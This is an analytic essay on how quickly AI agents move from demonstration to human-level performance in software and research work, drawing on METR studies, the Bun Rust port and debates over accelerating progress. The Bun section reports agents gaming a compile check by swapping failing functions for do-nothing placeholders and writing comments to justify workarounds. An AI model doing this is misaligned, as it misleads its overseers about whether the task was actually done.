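Randomised trials by METR are consistent with such a change. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on issues in their own projects and randomly decided, for each issue, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. These developers knew their projects well, so they could do each task quickly themselves, and the time spent checking the AI's work counted for more.

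By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models speed developers up materially (*Progress Report*, 2026), but it no longer considered the trial's design reliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. If a developer has ten tasks and withholds the four on which AI would help most, the trial measures only the other six. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

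Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. A developer who supervises three tasks at once for two hours has worked two hours, but timing each task separately gives a total of six. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time.

The mistaken impressions in the 2025 trial are a reason to be careful with surveys. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Their answers show that the researchers value the agents highly, but don't measure how much faster the researchers finish their projects.

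### More code, but not as much more software

Agent usage is also a poor measure of what agents achieve. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Valued at the company's list prices, the median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in August to $2,400 a day in October. That figure includes failed attempts, so it would rise even if the extra work were useless.

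Measures of activity have also risen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that code shipped per active contributor is several times its pre-2025 level. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown considerably. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to collect and hard to interpret.

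AI laboratories work to produce better models, so if agents speed up that work, the models should improve faster. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only modestly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. This is a weak test, because agents did little of the work early in that period, and METR's investigation of Anthropic found a larger effect from AI-assisted research.

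Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for the same gap between activity and output in software development. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their findings, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how the rest of the work can absorb a gain in coding. If writing code takes a share w of the time behind a release, and AI makes it s times faster, the number of releases rises by a factor of

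1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

An increase of 180% means s is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if w is about 36%. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because designing, reviewing, testing and coordinating would take as long as before. The true share may differ, since 180% is the top of the range and more activity is not exactly the same as faster coding.

The formula also assumes that a release needs the same amount of review as before, which may be too optimistic. If each person in a team of five writes two changes a week and each change takes an hour to review, reviewing takes ten hours a week. If everyone writes 2.8 times as many changes, it takes 28 hours, and longer still if neither the reviewers nor the colleague who submitted the code wrote it. The team can spend more time on reviews, let changes wait, or check them less carefully. Checking them less carefully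 leads later to faults and to code that is hard to change.

Coordination grows in a similar way. Two agents can each write a correct change in an hour, but if both alter the same part of the program, someone has to decide which design to keep. Other steps, such as finding out what a customer needs or agreeing on a release date, don't get shorter when the code is written faster. In a comment on a similar chart from Anthropic, the computer scientist Narayanan predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He points out that many teams already have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster. He adds that it is unclear whether users are better off, and that there are signs of worse code, harder maintenance and burnout.

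This remaining work probably won't stay out of reach, however. Agents have already reduced some of the coordination between people. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. If agents also halved the time for everything other than writing code, the number of releases in the calculation above would rise by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.3.

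## Very large projects with an automatic check, and work that needs judgement

Two jobs can take a person equally long and still differ greatly in how well agents do them. An engineer might need a year to translate a large program into another programming language, or to work out how to test whether an AI system is dangerous. The translator can run the old program's tests every few minutes to see what is still wrong, but the person designing the safety test may not find out for months whether it is any good. In 2026 agents completed some very large jobs of the first kind but did poorly on the second kind.

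### Why length matters less when errors are visible

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains this difference in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He is writing about software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. An agent can write tests for such a task and then keep changing the program until it passes. A bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project, because a test fails and the agent tries something else.

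The table extends the earlier calculation for 20-step projects, in which an agent makes an error in 5% of steps and repairs some of them. It gives the longest project the agent can complete at two success rates.

| Errors repaired | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 |
| 90% | 140 | 21 |
| 99% | 1,400 | 210 |
| 99.9% | 14,000 | 2,100 |

An agent that misses a tenth as many errors can finish a project ten times as long, and one that misses none could finish a project of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects that, beyond a certain point, each doubling of the time horizon on these tasks will be easier than the last. The arithmetic alone doesn't show this, because going from catching 99% of errors to catching 99.9% might be very hard. The last errors are probably the hardest to expose with tests.

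Companies can train models against an automatic check, and agents can use it while they work. Greenblatt thinks the second use helps more. That may explain why agents did so badly on SlopCodeBench, where they never see the tests.

### Years at 50%, days at 90%

Greenblatt estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% time horizon for these tasks was between a month and several years if the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, when he had expected only about four times. He expected the 50% horizon to be years to decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be "more like hours or days than months".

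Agents may finish half of all year-long projects and still fail one in ten day-long ones. The repair model does not predict such a wide gap. In the table, the 50% figure is always about 6.6 times the 90% figure, but a working year is about 250 times as long as a working day. Greenblatt attributes the wider gap to differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

If the 50% horizon is 250 times the 90% horizon, then on METR's curve the transit from 20% to 80% success on tasks of a given length takes ten doublings of the horizon. That is three years at 3.6 months per doubling, and it would take less than two years only if the horizon doubled in under 2.4 months. Agents could therefore succeed on half of year-long projects by the end of 2026, as Greenblatt forecast, and still take more than two years to go from demonstration to dependable work.

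METR's November update, which reported a horizon of about 40 hours, allows a rough check on the forecast. Twenty times that horizon is 800 hours, or roughly five working months. A one-year horizon would require a factor of 50. The forecast could still be right, since Greenblatt considered even factors well above 100 plausible, but METR had changed its tasks by November, so the old factor may no longer apply.

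Greenblatt's own trials had mixed results. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years, with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, at best about a third of a project. One program came close to a commercial product in some respects, or even beat it, but it had bugs and missing features. The agents also tended to stop too early, and he had to remind them to continue. He does not name the projects, so nobody else can check these results.

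### Half a million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun is a public example of such a project. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for installing, packaging and testing them. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust between 4 and 14 May. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

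In Zig, programmers have to write the code that releases memory. A program can crash if it releases the same memory twice or uses memory it has already released, and Bun had many such bugs. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that the rewrite would take a small team a full year, during which they would have to stop fixing bugs.

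He ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out work to many agents. In a typical workflow, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the busiest times, 64 agents worked in parallel. The checks differed from stage to stage:

| Stage | Main check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate 1,448 files | Reviewing agents | None of the code worked at first |
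| Make the code compile | Rust's compiler | It reported about 16,000 errors |
| Make the program behave like the old one | Bun's existing tests | Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days |
| Repeat on Linux, macOS and Windows | The same tests | All passed on 14 May |

The third stage depended on Bun's unusual set of tests, which contains about a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Many large programs have fewer tests, or tests in the same language as the program.

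The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that agents wrote the first translation in about two days. They spent most of the remaining time finding and fixing errors, as Greenblatt's argument would predict.

The reviewing agents caught mistakes that the compiler accepted. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection and free its memory a moment later, but Rust automatically freed that memory as soon as the surrounding block ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The reviewer saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and was instructed to assume the code was wrong.

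### One engineer's part in the work

Sumner made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure, so the agents did not have to design a new one. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

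For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for instance, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands.

A later problem shows why one automatic check was not enough. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders, which can compile without doing anything useful. He also noticed long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within a few hours. Bun's tests would probably have exposed many of the placeholders later, but an engineer who knew what the code was for noticed the pattern first.

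Sumner also knew this job unusually well. He had written the first version of Bun, starting by translating another program into Zig line by line. Someone who did not know the program might have needed much longer to write the guide or notice that agents were cutting corners.

### What later use showed

The Rust version was soon in wide use. On 19 July Willison reported finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Wide use is stronger evidence than the test results, because users do things that the tests don't cover.

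However, Anthropic owns both products, so its decision to use the new version was not an independent endorsement. Willison also noted that version 1.4.0, the one in Claude Code, was not yet available outside Bun's preview builds, so many people who used Bun directly were probably still on the Zig version. Wide use is also weak evidence of how many smaller faults remain. To measure that, someone would have to compare crashes and memory leaks in the two versions under similar use.

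Sumner also planned to make the code look more like ordinary Rust after the release, and to reduce the parts marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules. The port therefore matched the old program's tested behaviour before it delivered all the benefits of Rust. Maintainers who judge code by how easy it is to change might not yet call it finished.

### Is two years too slow?

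If agents were at the demonstration stage on very large, well-specified projects in February 2026, they reached human level quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra describes agents that month writing a web browser or a C compiler, or porting a giant game, though "not perfectly". Such work would take a person many weeks or months. The Bun port passed all its tests three months later and was in production within five. Human level here means doing what Sumner estimates a small team could do in a year, as measured by Bun's own tests.

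The comparison has two weaknesses. A port starts from a complete design, which the author of a new browser does not have. Bun is also a single success, and successes get more publicity than failures. Anthropic says its individual developers migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month. This makes it less likely that Bun was a fluke, but the success rate is unknown because Anthropic lists only completed migrations.

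The answer also depends on whether supervised work counts as reaching human level. One engineer with agents ported Bun in 11 days, which would have taken a small team a year, so a forecast made in February that supervised ports of well-tested programs were two years away would have been far too slow. If agents must do such a port without an expert watching them, the Bun port doesn't show that they can.

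### When a check is not enough

Some tasks are easy to check but still need new ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Anyone can time a run, but finding a change that makes it faster is hard. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to beat a training-speed record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster. METR calls its estimate very uncertain. It rests on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses about past work.

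The speedrun's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, but many were not very original. Greenblatt saw something similar when he asked agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. They made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The agents could reject bad ideas by measuring the results, but this did not help them come up with good ones.

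### Designing tests and judging arguments

Work that needs judgement often has no such measurement. METR included some tasks of this kind in its November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

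The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs the staff scored, since a small sample can contain no successes by chance. Scoring designs only as "useful" or "not useful" also hides progress, because a design that a researcher could fix in an afternoon counts the same as nonsense, even though it would be a sign that useful designs were close. The press account gives no scores for the philosophical arguments, so it is unclear how far behind people the models were.

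*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which agreement was high. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60%.

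Guessing would score 50%, so Fable 5 covered a little over a third of the gap between guessing and the human score. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 50% to 70%. The model therefore probably did worse than the researchers, and may have done hardly better than chance.

These results don't clearly show that designing evaluations had reached the party-trick stage, which requires at least an occasional success. Judging proposals may have been just entering it. Agents can still contribute to research that needs some judgement. Greenblatt had them complete parts of fairly straightforward safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and he often made up for it by having them do more work of low value. An agent that cannot tell which of ten experiments is worth running can run all ten if they are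 cheap, but somebody has to choose among them if each costs a million dollars.

Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills. He suggests it depends mainly on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, where progress may be two to three times slower than for AI overall. At that pace, going from demonstration to human level would take four to six years for judgement if it takes two for coding. Greenblatt is guessing from his experience with the models, and he also thought pretraining progress might speed up in 2026.

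### A clock for judgement

Measuring a transit time requires a score that means the same thing at the start and at the end. Results on a fixed set of tests are comparable between 2026 and 2028, but the judgement of METR's staff could change over that time. If AI-designed evaluations became common, staff might stop calling the ordinary ones useful, and the measured success rate could stay at zero even as the designs improved.

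The human score also depends on which pairs are included. Baig and colleagues got 77% partly because they kept pairs on which researchers agreed. With more contentious pairs, human agreement might be 65%, and a model at 60% would look close to human level without having improved. The small number of pairs also makes the start hard to date. Reducing the standard error from five percentage points to one would require about 2,400 pairs instead of 92.

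METR could correct for changing standards as it did in its study of maintainers, by dividing the AI success rate by the rate for human designs, because stricter reviewers would lower both rates. Another way would be to have models judge old research proposals whose results are now known. Researchers would have to keep those results unpublished, since a model might otherwise have been trained on them.

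## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives one defensible start and finish for each of the eight cases. The last case has two rows because agents did much better on very large projects that had a way to check the result than on work that needs judgement.

| Case | Start | Finish | Transit time | Human yardstick | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | July 2021 | May 2024, at 90% | 2 years 10 months | None measured | Tests |
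| Programming contests | February 2022 | December 2023, top 15% | 1 year 10 months | Contest entrants | Hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | October 2023 | Late 2025, at 80% | Just over 2 years | None measured | The projects' own tests |
| Mixed timed tasks | 20% success | 80% success | 14 to 25 months at the recent pace (calculated) | Skilled newcomers, timed | Automatic checks |
| Computer use | April 2024 | December 2025, at 72.6% | 1 year 8 months | Students new to the software | Scripts |
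| Code that maintainers accept | Unclear | Not reached by September 2025 | Unknown, perhaps over 3 years | Human patches | Maintainers |
| Everyday work at OpenAI | About March 2026 | Not reached by October 2026 | 15 to 19 months if the pace holds | None measured | An AI classifier |
| Very large projects with a check | February 2026 | May 2026, under supervision | 3 months, one project | One engineer's estimate | Tests and a compiler |
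| Work that needs judgement | Not clearly begun | Not reached | Unknown | Researchers | Experts |

Short functions, contests, bug fixing and computer use took about 25 months on average to go from demonstration to human level. That supports the premise that several coding tasks took about two years, but the average depends heavily on the thresholds. It is about one year using the shortest defensible time for each of the four, and nearly three and a half years using the longest.

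The comparisons with people are less reliable than the dates. Only two of those four cases, contests and computer use, have scores from people who did the same tasks, and the people in the computer-use test were beginners. The evidence therefore supports the premise better as a claim about reaching high scores than as a claim about matching people.

Every case with a finish date had an automatic check. The cases that relied on people or an AI model to judge the work are all unfinished, perhaps because such work takes longer or because it started later. None of them is a clear counterexample to the two-year figure yet, because an unfinished case counts against it only after running for more than two years. Everyday work at OpenAI had run for seven months by October 2026, and judgement may not have started. Maintainer acceptance has probably run for longer, but the newest model in METR's comparison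 dates from September 2025.

### Why finished tasks are a biased sample

The next premise is that the finished tasks are representative of software work. One of several reasons to doubt this is that designers tend to choose benchmark tasks just beyond the reach of current models. The time to human level on a new benchmark is therefore usually measured from a point when progress is about to begin, and it is seldom measured at all for tasks on which models are stuck.

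Benchmark designers also need an easy way to score the results. Naam argues that this biases them towards well-defined tasks and away from messy work, even within computer science.

Once a benchmark is famous, developers have a reason to train for it. For example, AGI, Inc. trained partly on OSWorld tasks, and SWE-bench came with thousands of similar tasks for training. Developers don't compete publicly on maintaining a company's internal billing system, so models may improve more slowly at that than at an equally hard famous benchmark.

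People also remember the tasks on which AI has reached human level. Suppose AI first demonstrates twenty tasks on the same day, then reaches human level on ten of them after two years and on the other ten after six. Three years after the demonstrations, a list of AI's successes will include only the ten tasks that took two years, although the average for all twenty is four.

Censoring causes the same error even when researchers keep records of every task. Suppose they follow eleven tasks from the party-trick stage. Five reach human level after 18, 22, 24, 26 and 30 months, a mean of 24. The other six have not reached it after more than 30 months. The median is the sixth shortest duration, which belongs to one of those six tasks, so it is more than 30 months. The mean is more than (120 + 6 × 30)/11, or about 27 months, and could be far higher.

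It matters how long the unfinished tasks have been running. If all six had started only ten months ago, they would be no evidence against a 24-month figure. When some tasks are old and others new, statisticians can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each task only for as long as someone has observed it.

Suppose three of the six have run for more than 30 months and three for only ten. The three recent ones leave the count at ten months, so eight tasks remain. The unfinished share falls to 7/8 when one task finishes at 18 months, then to 6/8 at 22 months, 5/8 at 24 and 4/8 at 26, so the estimated median is 26 months.

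The method assumes that recent tasks will behave like older ones. This is doubtful for software, because the tasks that have been tracked longest are mostly those that were easiest to turn into benchmarks. No statistical correction can supply durations for kinds of work that nobody has followed for long enough. Selection and censoring are therefore reasons to doubt that the tasks that have already reached human level are representative, but they don't show that other tasks take longer.

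### Does one ability drive all the scores?

The best reason to expect other tasks to follow is that a single general ability may drive most of the improvement. If bug fixing and spreadsheet work depend on the same ability, a model that gains more of it should improve at both, and also at untested tasks that require it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is built on this idea. Like METR's time horizon, it puts old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method in their Rosetta Stone paper. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

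score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the function that METR uses to turn a number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only benchmark A, a new one took only benchmark B, and a third took both. The third model's results indicate how much harder B is than A, which puts the other two on a common scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by convention, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the resulting scale.

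A single number for each model would fit scores on different benchmarks badly if those scores did not move together. Progress on different measures has also changed pace together. Epoch AI found that three measures had accelerated: its own index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. For each of these, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fitted the data from 2023 onwards. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rates are uncertain.

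This supports the premise that the finished tasks are representative, at least of other tasks with benchmarks. However, the measures are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same models. Progress also did not speed up on Epoch AI's fourth measure as it did on the others.

Even if one ability drove every score, it would not follow that every task takes two years. For a score to rise from 20% to 80%, α(C − D) has to rise by 2.77, so C has to rise by 2.77/α. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models, three invented slopes give:

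| Slope α | Points from 20% to 80% | Transit time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 28 | 2 years |
| 0.2 | 14 | 1 year |

When a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, scores rise gradually as ability improves, so the time from demonstration to human level could differ fourfold among tasks that all depend on the same ability.

Scores on two benchmarks can also be correlated while rising at very different speeds. If the best score on one benchmark is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years, and the best score on another is 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the correlation is perfect. But the first score rises from 20% to 80% in three years, while the second would need thirty years to cover the same range at its current pace.

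Correlation also provides little evidence about work that nobody has measured. The index covers only tasks that have benchmarks, so it can't show whether advising a customer to drop a feature depends on the same ability.

### Or does progress follow the checks?

A rival explanation is that models improve fastest where good work is easy to tell from bad and where developers train them most. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) applies this to AI research. Testing a new prompt or a change to the software around a finished model takes few resources, so agents can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Finding out whether a change to pretraining will work at full scale takes far more resources, so researchers have to think harder before they try one. Agents should therefore contribute to research on prompts and surrounding software sooner than to research on pretraining.

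Both explanations fit the cases that have finished, but they differ on tasks that are hard to check. If a shared ability matters most, such tasks may start later but should then improve about as fast as the others. If checks matter most, these tasks should also improve more slowly.

The evidence on speed is mixed. METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidy ones, and the success rates at OpenAI imply that everyday work goes from demonstration to human level in less than two years. But the rate at which maintainers accept models' code appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, although the difference could be due to chance. Greenblatt guesses that judgement is improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

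None of these cases is a good test of work that is hard to check, because METR's messier tasks still had automatic checks and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. There is therefore some evidence that the finished tasks are representative of messy work with a clear result, but very little that they are representative of work where experts disagree about what a good result is.

The two explanations can also both be right. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks helped produce reasoning models, which did better at fixing bugs as well as at contests. Part of the gain from training on checkable tasks may therefore carry over to tasks without automatic checks. If half of it does, models would take four years to make the progress on those tasks that they make in two years on similar checkable ones.

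### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The remaining premise is that whatever drove the improvement will continue. The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team studied computing power, staffing, surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

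The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

METR's overall judgement was less precise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

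The result depends partly on which models METR included. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, did not include all of the newest models. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

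If transit times shorten in proportion to the speed-up, each estimate has a different consequence for a task that would have taken two years:

| Speed-up | Basis | Two years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's analyses | 22 months |
| 1.4 | Other companies' models included | 17 months |
| 1.9 | Main estimate for Anthropic | 13 months |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's analyses | 8 months |

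The 1.4 figure is probably the most relevant of these to the two-year pattern. A transit time ends when the first system from any company reaches human level, so it doesn't get shorter when one company catches up with another.

### Catching up, or a larger training run?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises the possibility that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company sped up once, so the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as they originally did.

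If that is right, Anthropic's speed-up is weak evidence that AI as a whole is about to improve faster. But it isn't evidence of a slowdown, because on nostalgebraist's reading each company kept its faster pace after speeding up.

80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic trained its Mythos model with much more computing power than its earlier models, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose an index used to rise 14 points a year and then rose 26 points in one year, 1.9 times as fast. If 6 of the 26 points came from a one-off jump, the other 20 are 1.4 times the old rate.

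The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means everyone else can see only the weaker part of the evidence.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

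Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

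The remaining public evidence is suggestive. 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. In informal polls in October 2026, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

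Cotra (2026), who did not take part in her METR colleagues' investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require such a large effect on individuals. In her model, an AI system's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software improvements, so their growth rates add. If both contribute equally at first and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

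Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when researchers work faster. This is close to the employees' 12, but the model is rough and the poll was casual, so their agreement doesn't confirm either figure.

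Other researchers attribute more of the acceleration to spending. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the argument about experiments precise. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

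labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where R&D compute is the computing power used to test ideas. To triple software progress with labour alone, labour would have to rise about sevenfold. If R&D compute also tripled, a tripling of labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

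80,000 Hours reports that Tadepalli had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. He therefore accepts the speed-up and disputes only its cause. Part of the dispute is over how to classify the contribution of the extra computing power, which Anthropic may have bought because AI had made its researchers faster.

How long the speed will last still depends on its cause. If it comes mainly from AI's own contribution, each better model can help build the next, but if it comes mainly from spending, keeping up the pace requires ever more money. METR's findings support the premise that improvement will continue, at least for the near future. But if transit times shrink in proportion, the findings are also evidence against a fixed figure of two years, because the same tasks would go from demonstration to human level in less time.

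### What could slow progress down

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. Even if METR is right, 12 months covers only the first half of the two-year path for a task that reaches the demonstration stage today.

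Two researchers at METR (2026) list reasons why an acceleration might not last. Data could run short, as could computing power for training, experiments or running the models. AI might also become good at particular parts of research without being able to do the rest. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

How much a shortage of computing power would matter depends on whether extra labour can make up for it. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, it partly can. With R&D compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and there is no upper limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the possibility that labour and compute are gross complements, which means that neither is much use without more of the other. One formula of this kind, with the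 same weights, is

software progress = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

where L and C are labour and R&D compute as multiples of their present amounts. With C fixed at 1, ten times as much labour only doubles the rate of progress, and unlimited labour makes it 2.2 times as fast. Researchers would have more ideas than they could test. An AI company in this position could speed up sharply for a year and then find that even much better agents made little difference.

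Money is another possible limit. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. That revenue helps pay for more computing power, but it can't keep growing at the latest rate for long. At that rate, a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would pass $6 trillion after two years and $51 trillion after three, which is over 40% of the world's annual output. If revenue growth slows, growth in spending on computing power has to slow too, unless investors make up the difference.

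Electricity could become scarce before money does. A company can order more chips within months, but new power stations and grid connections often take years. Companies might also slow down on purpose. During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

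Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how a limit on training compute would change the two-year figure. If training compute and software had contributed equally to AI progress, and training compute stopped growing, AI would improve half as fast at the old rate of software progress, and a two-year transit would take four years. If software now improves three times as fast as it used to, AI would instead improve 1.5 times as fast as before, and the transit would take 16 months. That is probably too optimistic, because whatever stopped training compute from growing would probably also leave researchers with less computing power for experiments. The premise that improvement will continue is therefore safer for the next year than for the rest of a two-year transit.
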